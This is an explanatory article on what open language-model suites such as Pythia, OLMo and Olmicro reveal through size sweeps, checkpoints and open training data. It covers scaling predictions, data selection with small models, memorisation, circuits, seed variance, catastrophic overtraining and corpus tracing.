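The largest Olmicro model has about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its pretraining took about 140 times as much compute. A difference between two Olmicro models reflects both more parameters and more text. To separate the two effects, a researcher could compare the finished 275M model with the 2.7B model's checkpoint at around 423 billion tokens, but the larger model would be only partway through pretraining.

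A fixed ratio suits developers, who usually want to know what to expect from a bigger model built the same way. But when the two later stages are included, the ratio for the finished Olmicro models falls from about 2,950 tokens per parameter for the smallest to 2,080 for the largest. OLMo 2 fixes neither the number of tokens nor the ratio. By Ai2's token counts, the ratio is at most about 385 for the 13B model and 188 for the 32B model.

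The table also shows that compute explains little of the difference between suites. Olmicro 275M appears to do better than Pythia 12B on multiple-choice questions, though it was pretrained with about a fortieth of the compute. If it is better, something other than compute must be the reason, perhaps the data, the architecture or training on more tokens per parameter.

### Predicting a slightly larger model

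Researchers often use small models to predict the behaviour of larger ones, and the size of the gap matters. Interpolation means estimating a result for a size between two existing models, such as a 1-billion-parameter Olmicro model from the 810M and 1.4B ones. Extrapolation by a small factor goes beyond the largest model in the data, but someone can still train the larger model and check the prediction. Extrapolation to the frontier covers a much larger gap in compute, and the suite has no frontier-scale model to check the prediction against.

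Ai2 tested extrapolation by a small factor with Olmicro. It fitted a trend line to the average scores of the four smaller models on OlmoBaseEval and extended the line to the 2.7B model, which it had left out of the fit. The prediction was within 0.3 points of the real score of 56.5. The line is log-linear, meaning that the score rises by the same number of points each time the size is multiplied by the same factor:

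score = *a* + *b* × log(size)

This is an impressive result for a simple formula, but the extrapolation is short. The 2.7B model has about twice as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and used almost four times the pretraining compute. The result is also a single prediction of an average across five groups of tests, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

The same formula shows why a good fit over a small range of sizes guarantees little over a larger one. Between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, a roughly tenfold increase in size, the average rose by 29 points. At that rate, it would reach the maximum of 100 at about 80 billion parameters. The line must therefore bend before then, and the five Olmicro models cannot show where.

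### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data. A company with 25 candidate datasets cannot afford to train a large model on each, so it trains small models on them instead and keeps the dataset that gives the best results. It usually doesn't train a large model on the rejected datasets, so it doesn't find out whether it chose correctly.

Magnusson and colleagues designed DataDecide to find out. They prepared 25 "data recipes". These included well-known text collections and variants of them, such as versions with the code removed or a stricter quality filter. On each recipe they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. To save compute, they stopped the second and third runs of the smaller models early.

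The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. In each pair, the better recipe is the one whose 1-billion-parameter models have the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small models' scores favor the same recipe, and guessing would give 50%. Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave about 80%. Each of these models needed only about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model, because compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

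Magnusson and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method, which fits a curve to several sizes. One equation relates compute, *C*, to the loss, *L*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Another converts the loss into accuracy on a test:

*L* = *A* / *C*^α + *E*

accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

The remaining letters are constants they estimated from the small models. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second equation describes an S-shaped curve between a lowest and a highest accuracy. They tested eight versions of this approach, and with the same compute, none gave better decisions than the simple ranking.

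In principle, the curves should have an advantage, because a ranking at one size cannot reveal a crossover, where a recipe that is worse at 150 million parameters becomes better at 1 billion. Magnusson and colleagues note that the ranking's high accuracy implies relatively few crossovers. They also saw the trends cross often, but could not easily tell real crossovers from random variation between runs.

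The predictions were much better on some tests than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they were consistent even with 100,000 times less compute than the target model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions that beat a trivial one came from partly trained models of the target size. On HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a passage, predictions were uninformative below a certain amount of compute and improved steadily above it.

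Part of the problem is that accuracy doesn't improve until the right answer becomes the model's top choice. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 5% to 20%, but still gives a wrong answer 40%. It gets the question wrong both times. Magnusson and colleagues therefore tried using continuous proxy metrics from the small models, such as the average probability of the right answer, to predict accuracy in the large ones. This made several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests, more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute, which is about the compute needed to fully train a model with 10 million parameters.

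Even with proxy metrics, predictions of accuracy on two common mathematics tests stayed close to chance. They exceeded 80% only when the researchers also scored the large models by probability instead of accuracy. That makes the task easier, but a developer who wants correct answers may not care about the probabilities. The proxies' advantage also faded as the small models approached the target size, where ordinary accuracy tended to predict better.

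DataDecide is good evidence that small models can help choose data for models several times larger. It tests only one ratio of tokens to parameters, and its largest models have 1 billion parameters. A developer might use the same method to choose data for a 70-billion-parameter model, but DataDecide does not test whether the method works at that scale.

### An effect that appears only in larger models

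Small models can also fail to show an effect at all. Biderman and colleagues found a link between accuracy and term frequency only in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after training step 65,000. For arithmetic, they asked questions such as "What is 23 times 7?", averaged the accuracy for each first number over all the second numbers, and compared it with how often the first number had appeared in the training text up to that checkpoint. For general knowledge, they used questions from the TriviaQA dataset and counted how often the main names and terms in a question and its answer appeared together.

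In multiplication, the gap in accuracy between the most and least frequent tenth of the numbers kept widening during training. Biderman and colleagues call this correlation between frequency and accuracy an emergent property of larger models, meaning that it appears at some model size instead of growing gradually from the smallest.

Compute alone does not explain this pattern, and the number of parameters and the amount of training text both seem to matter. By step 65,000, Pythia 2.8B had used about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. Pythia 1.4B had used slightly more by the end of its training, but the correlation was largely absent from models of its size. Pythia 12B had used that much by about step 14,500, long before the correlation appeared. This comparison is possible because Pythia trains every model size on the same text. In finished OLMo models, the number of parameters and the amount of text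 increase together.

The smallest models may show no effect, however, simply because they got nearly everything wrong, which left little room to do better on common numbers than on rare ones. Models below 1 billion parameters performed badly even late in training, and smaller models rarely answered correctly even with 16 worked examples in the prompt. The smallest models might still have given right answers a higher probability when the numbers were common, which accuracy would not reveal. The proxy metrics in DataDecide could be used to test this. If the probabilities did rise with frequency, the threshold would mark the size at which models start answering correctly, and the training text would influence smaller models too.

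Ai2 says that many of the abilities it measured are already evident in Olmicro's 275M model. The suite can show how those abilities improve with size, but not the size at which they first appear, because that is below its range.

### Which passages will a larger model memorise?

Memorisation is harder to predict because the prediction is about individual passages instead of an average. Suppose an engineer is about to train a large model on text that includes someone's medical record. She hopes to use a small model trained on the same text to find out whether the large one will be able to repeat the record.

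Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this approach with Pythia. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They then used each smaller model to predict what Pythia 12B would memorise. Precision is the share of the smaller model's memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that the smaller model also memorised. The last column of the table gives each model's training compute as a share of the 12B model's, calculated from non-embedding parameters.

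| Predictor | Precision | Recall | Share of the 12B model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 11% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 22% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 57% |

If a small model has memorised the medical record, the large one almost certainly will too. If the small model has not, that is much weaker evidence that the large one won't. Pythia 1.4B missed 446 of every 1,000 sequences that Pythia 12B memorised, and even the 6.9B model, which took more than half as much compute as the 12B, missed about 205. A missed warning is also worse than a false alarm, because it leaves the engineer with an expensive model that can leak the record, when a false alarm would have wasted only a cheap one.

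Checking the large model partway through training is not much better. The paper compared partly trained versions of Pythia 12B with the finished model, using only sequences that even the earliest version had processed. Recall was 0.500 after 16% of training, 0.809 after 72% and 0.916 after 86%, by which time the engineer would have spent most of the money. An earlier draft reported substantially higher recall for these checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, and the corrected paper revised its conclusions.

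Biderman and colleagues use the term "emergent memorization" for data that a large model memorises without any sign of it in smaller models. Memorisation as a whole can still be predictable, since earlier researchers had found regular trends in how much models memorise on average as they grow. But knowing that a larger model will memorise more sequences does not tell the engineer whether the medical record will be one of them. Similarly, an accurate prediction of Olmicro's average score should be no better a guide to its answer to a particular question.

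The definition of memorisation may account for some of the missed sequences, because a model that reproduces 31 of the 32 tokens is counted as not having memorised the sequence. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) followed memorisation in Pythia token by token and found that the strict measure detects it late. By step 10,000, the model could reproduce more than 80% of the text in sequences it would later memorise, almost double the figure for comparison sequences. This result concerns progress during training, but counting partial matches in small models might likewise help researchers predict earlier what larger models will memorise.

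### From the suite to the frontier

A small model's failure to show an effect is therefore weak evidence that a frontier system lacks it. Pythia's smaller models did not show the link with term frequency, and they did not memorise many of the passages that the largest one did, though all were trained on the same text. Finding a property in a small model is stronger evidence in the case of memorisation, where precision was high, but that depended on the models sharing their training data. A passage that Pythia memorised may never have appeared in a commercial model's data.

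Developers commonly use small models to predict the behaviour of models 10 to 100 times larger, according to Biderman and colleagues' study of memorisation. They can give the small models the same data and recipe as the large one, and check the prediction when the large model is finished. An outsider who extends a trend from Pythia or Olmicro is predicting how a larger member of that suite would behave, and frontier systems are built with different data and recipes. If she applies the prediction to a frontier system and it is wrong, she cannot tell whether the trend changed at larger sizes or the different data and recipe caused the error.

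## What checkpoints and repeated runs show about learning

Checkpoints let researchers follow a single model through training to find out when an ability appeared and what else changed at that time, whereas a size sweep compares finished models of different sizes.

### A checkpoint study, step by step

The researcher first chooses which checkpoints to test. Many basic abilities develop early, so she often spaces the checkpoints logarithmically, with each trained on a fixed multiple of the previous one's tokens. She gives every checkpoint the same test and finds the interval in which the result changes. Then she looks for something else that happened in that interval, such as the formation of a new component, the growth of another ability or the arrival of a particular training text.

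Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, used this method to study how well language models predict brain activity. A model's internal activity can help predict the brain activity of people who hear the same text. As the model trains, the predictions improve more for the left hemisphere, which is dominant for language, than for the right. To find out which ability develops alongside this gap, they used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, and brain scans of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. The gap opened abruptly, in the same interval that the model began to assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. It did not coincide with progress in arithmetic, in matching brackets or in tests of knowledge and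 reasoning. Two Pythia models gave similar results.

With ten checkpoints over that range, each had trained on about 2.5 times as many tokens as the last, so the study can date a change only to within that factor. Any other ability that developed in the same interval would match the gap equally well. The comparisons with arithmetic and reasoning rule out some candidates but do not show that learning grammar causes the gap. To test a cause, a researcher has to intervene, for example by retraining from a checkpoint on altered data.

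When a model appears to learn something also depends on the measure. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. To test word forms, the paper compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect endings, such as "books" and "book" after "I love". Pythia 70M and Pythia 12B both began to favour the correct forms within about 100 million training tokens, and the preference levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. To test meaning, the paper measured how closely a word's internal representation resembled its representation at the final checkpoint. In Pythia, this similarity levelled off only after 100 billion tokens.

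The measure for meaning is less convincing, because a model necessarily approaches its final state as training ends. Olmo 3 7B's similarity to its final state levelled off after about 2 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as in Pythia, but both points came about a third of the way through training. The measure may therefore reflect the length of the run more than the amount of text a model needs to learn what words mean.

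### Circuits that keep their method and change their parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses Pythia's checkpoints to study circuits, the smallest sets of components and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. To test a proposed circuit, a researcher runs a normal sentence through the model but replaces all activity outside the circuit with activity from an altered sentence that calls for a different answer. If the model still gives the original answer, the circuit is enough to produce it.

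They chose four tasks that small models can learn:

- Indirect object identification: after "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna".
- Gendered pronouns: it should refer to Paul as "he".
- Greater-than: if a war began in 1732 and ended in "17__", it should supply a number above 32.
- Subject-verb agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", not "is".

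Tigges and colleagues used an automated method to estimate the importance of every connection in a model, then searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the full model's performance. They repeated the search throughout training in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tested only behaviour in Pythia 6.9B and 12B because finding the circuits would have taken too much computing power.

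The components formed after similar amounts of text in models of every size. In most models, induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name into the answer, appeared between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks sooner. The two largest models learned indirect object identification about as fast as Pythia 160M, and more slowly than the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

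Individual heads did not keep their functions. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. Near the end of training, the head that contributed most to continuing a series, such as the days of the week, lost that function just as a head in another layer became better at it.

To find out whether the model's overall method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia 160M identifies the indirect object at the end of training. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the remaining one. Copy suppression heads directly lower the probability of the repeated name. At checkpoints throughout training, the researchers switched off the heads responsible for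 each step and compared the effect with that of switching off every head that could influence the step. The first effect was generally more than 50% of the second, and more than 70% for the heads that produce the answer. These shares remained stable once the circuit had formed, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes. For example, Pythia 160M did not use one type of head that detects repeated names in the larger models.

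Circuits also contained more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Larger models have more components to begin with. Pythia also has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

These results support using small models as surrogates, at least for claims about the method a model uses. A claim that a particular head copies names, by contrast, may hold for only part of one training run. However, Tigges and colleagues followed the method through training for just one task in one model family, and they point out that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. If a task has only one workable solution, models of every size will solve it the same way.

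### The order in which skills appear

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues asked whether different model families learn skills in the same order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a capital city, and 38 tasks that combine simple ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. Their main comparison covers ten models: three sizes of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 7B, four sizes of Pythia, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, all within the first trillion tokens of training.

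Liu and colleagues counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, 80% in the main analysis. For every pair of models, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the skills emerged in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model, followed by simple changes to letters and word forms, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the combined tasks.

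The agreement is strong given that the families were trained on different data, but it seems to depend more on how similar the models are in capability than on whether they belong to the same family. OLMo 2 1B agreed better with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72), even though the two OLMo models share much more of their training recipe. The lowest correlation was between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M. A small model may therefore be a poor guide to the order in which a much stronger one will acquire skills.

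The correlation also depends on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues used a relative threshold, such as 80% of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can reach a relative threshold early without being able to do the task. That is a good reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but a fixed one also makes agreement more likely. Any model will tend to reach 80% on easy tasks first, and Liu and colleagues placed all the tasks that never crossed the threshold together at the end of the order. The high correlation therefore partly reflects the fact that the same tasks are difficult for different models.

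Liu and colleagues' claim that models learn simple skills before combinations of them has weaker support. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its components, but in 19 it emerged before one component and in three before both. They could also estimate the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations. The average error was 7 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model, but rose to 19 to 32 points when they used only the simple tasks. Much of the useful information therefore came from other combined tasks.

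Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed too poorly. This was sensible, since a model that never reaches the threshold has no order of learning to compare, but the smallest models remain untested as guides to that order. The checkpoints were also roughly 20 billion tokens apart. The heads that Tigges and colleagues dated had all formed by about 8 billion tokens, so skills that depend only on those heads could all seem to emerge at the same time.

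### Why one run is weak evidence

Most of these results come from one training run per model, so they may partly reflect that run's random seed. To measure this effect, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained Pythia with nine new seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. (The two smallest sizes are later additions to the original suite.) With the five existing runs, this makes 50 runs, ten at each size, and the release added about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changed both the starting parameters and the order and packing of documents into sequences, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

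Nearly all the runs at a given size reached similar accuracy, and larger models did better on tests that were not too hard for every size. The researchers also trained small classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and sentence structure from the models' internal activity. This information began to build up around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and levelled off by about step 10,000 for most tasks. The curves were very similar across sizes, with average correlations between sizes of at least 0.94. But between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the classifiers' accuracy fell at every size except 410 million parameters, most sharply in the smallest models. Someone who studied only Pythia 70M might mistake this decline for a normal part of training.

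The answers to individual questions were much less stable. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 onwards, *κ* was around 0.5. If two models would agree by chance on 25% of questions, a *κ* of 0.5 means they gave the same answer to about 62% of them. Two models can have the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. The average accuracy curve from one run may be a good guide to other runs, but the point in training when a model learned a particular fact probably is not.

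Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden loss spikes during training, and the finished models scored more than two standard deviations below the average for their size. No run at the smaller sizes was an outlier by this test. If seed 3 had been the only published run, researchers might have concluded that performance drops at 410 million parameters. Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, and *PolyPythias* does not cover the sizes above 410 million, where Biderman and colleagues found the link between accuracy and term frequency.

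The two failed runs differed from the others before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint with statistics of its parameters, such as their average size and variance, and used a statistical model to divide training into five phases. The failed runs entered one phase too early and never reached the next. The researchers could still identify these two runs, at 410 million parameters, using phases defined from smaller models, except the very smallest. But reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much of the cost of a failing run.

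### Unfinished models and missed beginnings

A checkpoint from the middle of training differs from a finished model because its learning rate has not yet come down. In Pythia and many other models, the rate follows a cosine curve. Leaving out the short warm-up at the start, the rate at step *t* of a run planned for *T* steps is

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ + ½(*r*₁ − *r*₀)(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

where *r*₁ is the highest rate and *r*₀ the final one. Halfway through Pythia's training, at step 71,500, the rate is still slightly more than half its peak. In a run planned to end at step 71,500, it would already have reached its minimum and the parameters would have had time to settle. A researcher who treats the checkpoint as "Pythia trained on half the data" will probably underestimate what that amount of data can achieve.

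The falling learning rate also complicates comparisons within a run, because later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in both the amount of text trained on and the learning rate. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the warm-up ended, and more slowly thereafter, roughly in line with the learning rate. Part of what looks like learning leveling off may therefore be the effect of smaller parameter updates.

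Some developers now use a warmup–stable–decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) chose it partly because it makes checkpoints comparable. Checkpoints from the constant part share the same schedule however long the run lasts, and a short additional decay can turn one of them into a finished model. In a trial of 100,000 steps, a decay of 20,000 steps produced a lower final loss than a cosine schedule. Finishing a checkpoint this way therefore takes extra compute, but far less than training a new model from the beginning.

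Checkpoint spacing causes a different problem, because no measurement can date a change that was over before the first available checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology* could not determine when Olmo 3 began to learn word forms, because Ai2 had not released checkpoints from early enough in training. For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2's separate set of early checkpoints reduces this problem. The release page, *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, lists steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 as the trained checkpoints shared with the official run, so the early set covers this period in about ten times as much detail.

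The first trained OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, at step 1,000, comes too late to show the first changes in how the model handles word forms. Pythia began assigning higher probability to correct word endings than to incorrect ones within about 100 million tokens, which would be fewer than 50 steps in OLMo 2 1B. The early checkpoints come from a separate run that differs slightly from the official one because training software and hardware do not reproduce calculations exactly. Researchers can measure the difference at the three steps where both runs have checkpoints.

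### Catastrophic overtraining and the dispute over its cause

Checkpoints can also serve as starting points for new training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, part of Ai2's first OLMo release, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued, but the fine-tuned versions eventually got worse, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. After fine-tuning on one common dataset, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

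They explain it with two opposing trends. Longer pretraining reduces the base model's loss, but it also makes the model more sensitive, so that the same change to its parameters does more damage. For a model pretrained on *T* tokens,

loss after fine-tuning = base loss(*T*) + damage(*T*)

where both losses refer to general text. At first, the base loss falls faster than the damage grows, so more pretraining helps. Beyond some point the damage grows faster, and more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

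Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo checkpoints came from a single run, so those with more tokens also had a lower learning rate, and either could have caused the result. To separate the two effects, they trained small models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete schedule ending at a learning rate of zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, the models with more pretraining deteriorated more. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, overtraining still appeared on some tasks but not others.

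They also proved that the effect occurs in a much simpler network, which has two linear layers and learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose the data have *d* dimensions and the noise has variance *γ*². Learning a feature of strength *σ* improves the network but also makes it more sensitive to the noise. Once *σ* falls below 2*dγ*², learning another feature increases the loss measured after the noise is added. This shows how overtraining can happen, though a real language model is far more complicated.

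Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, blame the lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. Their argument is based on sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves upward when the parameters move away from their current values. In simpler forms of training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate. If the rate falls to a tenth, that limit becomes ten times as high, and the model can settle at parameter values where sharpness is greater and fine-tuning does more harm. Rofin and colleagues concede that nobody has proved that large language models behave this way, but several experiments are consistent with it.

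They also fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models, including OLMo 1 and 2, at a range of learning rates. Among versions that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well, those trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the fine-tuning learning rate as well as on how long it was pretrained.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters using several methods of reducing the learning rate, and compared them with models whose rate stayed constant after the warm-up. The table shows how the constant-rate models scored relative to the best of the others.

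| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −1.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 8 billion | −0.8 points | +1.1 points |

The constant-rate models scored worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Their 0.3-point lead after fine-tuning could be due to chance, given how much scores varied between seeds in DataDecide. But Yano and colleagues found the same reversal when they added a mid-training stage, with leads of 0.8 and 1.1 points. A checkpoint whose learning rate is still high may therefore score worse on tests than a finished model but be a better starting point for fine-tuning.

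These results make the learning rate a plausible cause of the decline in OLMo-1B, but they do not rule out a separate effect of longer training. Springer and colleagues' small models all finished at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot explain why the longer-trained ones were more sensitive. However, a longer cosine schedule spends more steps at low rates, which could have made those models sharper. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how small disturbances alter training, also found that longer pretraining can make language models less stable during fine-tuning.

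The harm from overtraining also depends on the fine-tuning method. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared switching abruptly to instruction data with switching gradually and with keeping some pretraining text in the mix throughout. Both alternatives to the abrupt switch reduced the harm, so a long-pretrained model is not necessarily a poor choice for fine-tuning.

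It is also unclear how far the problem extends to larger models. Springer and colleagues did not find it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested up to 3 trillion training tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger models may not have trained for long enough to show it. Olmicro would be useful for checking this, because its finished models were trained on between 2,080 and 2,950 tokens per parameter.

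A better test of the cause would start with one long run at a constant learning rate. Researchers could take checkpoints at several token counts, give each the same short decay, and fine-tune them all the same way. If the checkpoints trained on more tokens still did worse, the learning-rate schedule could not explain the difference.

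## What open training data make testable

Checkpoints can show when a model changed, but explaining the change usually requires the training data. Searching the data for a passage takes little compute but gives little evidence about causes. Comparing a model's behaviour with statistics of its data gives somewhat better evidence. Changing the data and retraining the model gives the best evidence but takes much more compute.

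### Searching the corpus

When an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can look up where those words appear in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that does this. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches the pretraining, mid-training and post-training data, which total 3.2 billion documents and about 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds to trace an answer of average length.

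The speed comes from infini-gram, a search engine that keeps a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore together in the list, and the program can find them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. According to *Infini-gram* (2024), the index takes 7 bytes per token, which would be about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2's data.

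OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To find them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and picks the lowest results, which usually belong to long stretches with unusual words.
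3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the answer.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. Thousands of pages may mention the Space Needle and the World's Fair, and the model might have written the same sentence if any one of them had been missing. In another of their examples, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation, showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The match shows that the model had trained on the line, but because the calculation is standard, it doesn't show whether the model copied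 the line or worked it out.

The location of the matches can still be informative. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. This fits the paper's interpretation that the model does not simply copy its verdicts. However, a decision may be only a few words long, so it would contain few of the matching tokens even if it were copied.

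A failed search is also weak evidence that an answer is original, because OLMoTrace misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own method on snippets of seven tokens, but far worse on snippets of more than 15. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

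All of this depends on searching the corpus that the model was trained on. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) starts with a prize-winning short story that readers suspected a machine had written. Infini-gram can count how often the story's phrases occur in a public collection of text. But if a closed model wrote the story, nobody outside the company knows whether that collection was part of the model's training data.

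### Comparing behaviour with the data

Counting can reveal patterns that no single match would show. Many drug names have endings that indicate the type of drug, such as "-pril" or "-olol". Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes how Kaijie Mo of the University of Texas at Austin and her collaborators tested whether Olmo 3 7B has learned about individual drugs or only about the endings of their names. They replaced the ending of each name, the rest of it, or both with invented syllables, and measured how the model's answers changed.

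The model relied on the ending for 12–18% of the drugs, depending on the test format. For another 51–59%, it answered almost the same way about the real name as about an invented one, so it showed little sign of knowing the drug. Mo's team then counted how often each drug appeared in the training data and found that the model relied more on the ending for drugs that appeared less often.

A shortage of text is a likely explanation, but rare drugs may also differ from common ones in other ways, such as appearing in documents that are more technical. The link that Biderman and colleagues found between term frequency and accuracy in Pythia has the same weakness. A researcher could settle the matter by adding text about a randomly chosen subset of the rare drugs and retraining the model.

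Researchers who know the order of the training data can also test how a text's position in training relates to the model's behaviour. Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test whether a model is more likely to memorise text from late in training. Several of them had thought that a transformer takes in new information and then gradually reworks it, which would leave recent text closest to its original wording. If that were right, a developer could make a model less likely to memorise sensitive text by moving that text to the beginning of training.

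The Pythia researchers tested for memorisation by prompting the models with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checking whether they reproduced the next 32. The choice of 32 was largely arbitrary, because testing all reasonable lengths would have taken about as much computation as retraining all the models. The researchers then divided the training data, in its original order, into batches of 512 sequences and counted the memorised sequences in each batch.

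If position makes no difference and memorised sequences turn up independently of one another, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution. When the average is *λ* memorised sequences per batch, the probability of finding exactly *k* is

*P*(*k*) = *λ*^*k* × e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

If batches averaged two memorised sequences each, for example, about 14% would contain none and about 5% would contain five or more. If the model memorised late text more readily, counts would be unusually low in early batches and high in late ones, so they would be more spread out than the formula predicts.

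The counts for Pythia 12B fitted the formula extremely well, both with and without deduplication. Biderman and colleagues conclude that training order has little effect on memorisation. The test could miss a slight drift, which would widen the spread only a little, but a developer clearly can't rely on a medical record's place in the training order to keep it from being memorised. The researchers still recommend putting such text at the beginning, so that the developer can check for memorisation before training ends. That check is far from complete, because testing an early checkpoint of Pythia 12B missed much of the text that the final model had memorised.

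### Estimating which documents mattered

A frequency count gives every occurrence of a word the same weight. Influence methods try to estimate how much each document actually changed the model. Training on a document *d* moves the parameters by roughly −*η* × *g*(*d*), where *η* is the learning rate and *g*(*d*) is the gradient, the direction in which the document's loss rises fastest. The loss on a test question *q* then changes by approximately

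−*η* × (*g*(*q*) · *g*(*d*))

where the dot multiplies the two gradients together as vectors. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on the document lowers the loss on the question. Practical methods add various corrections to this basic idea.

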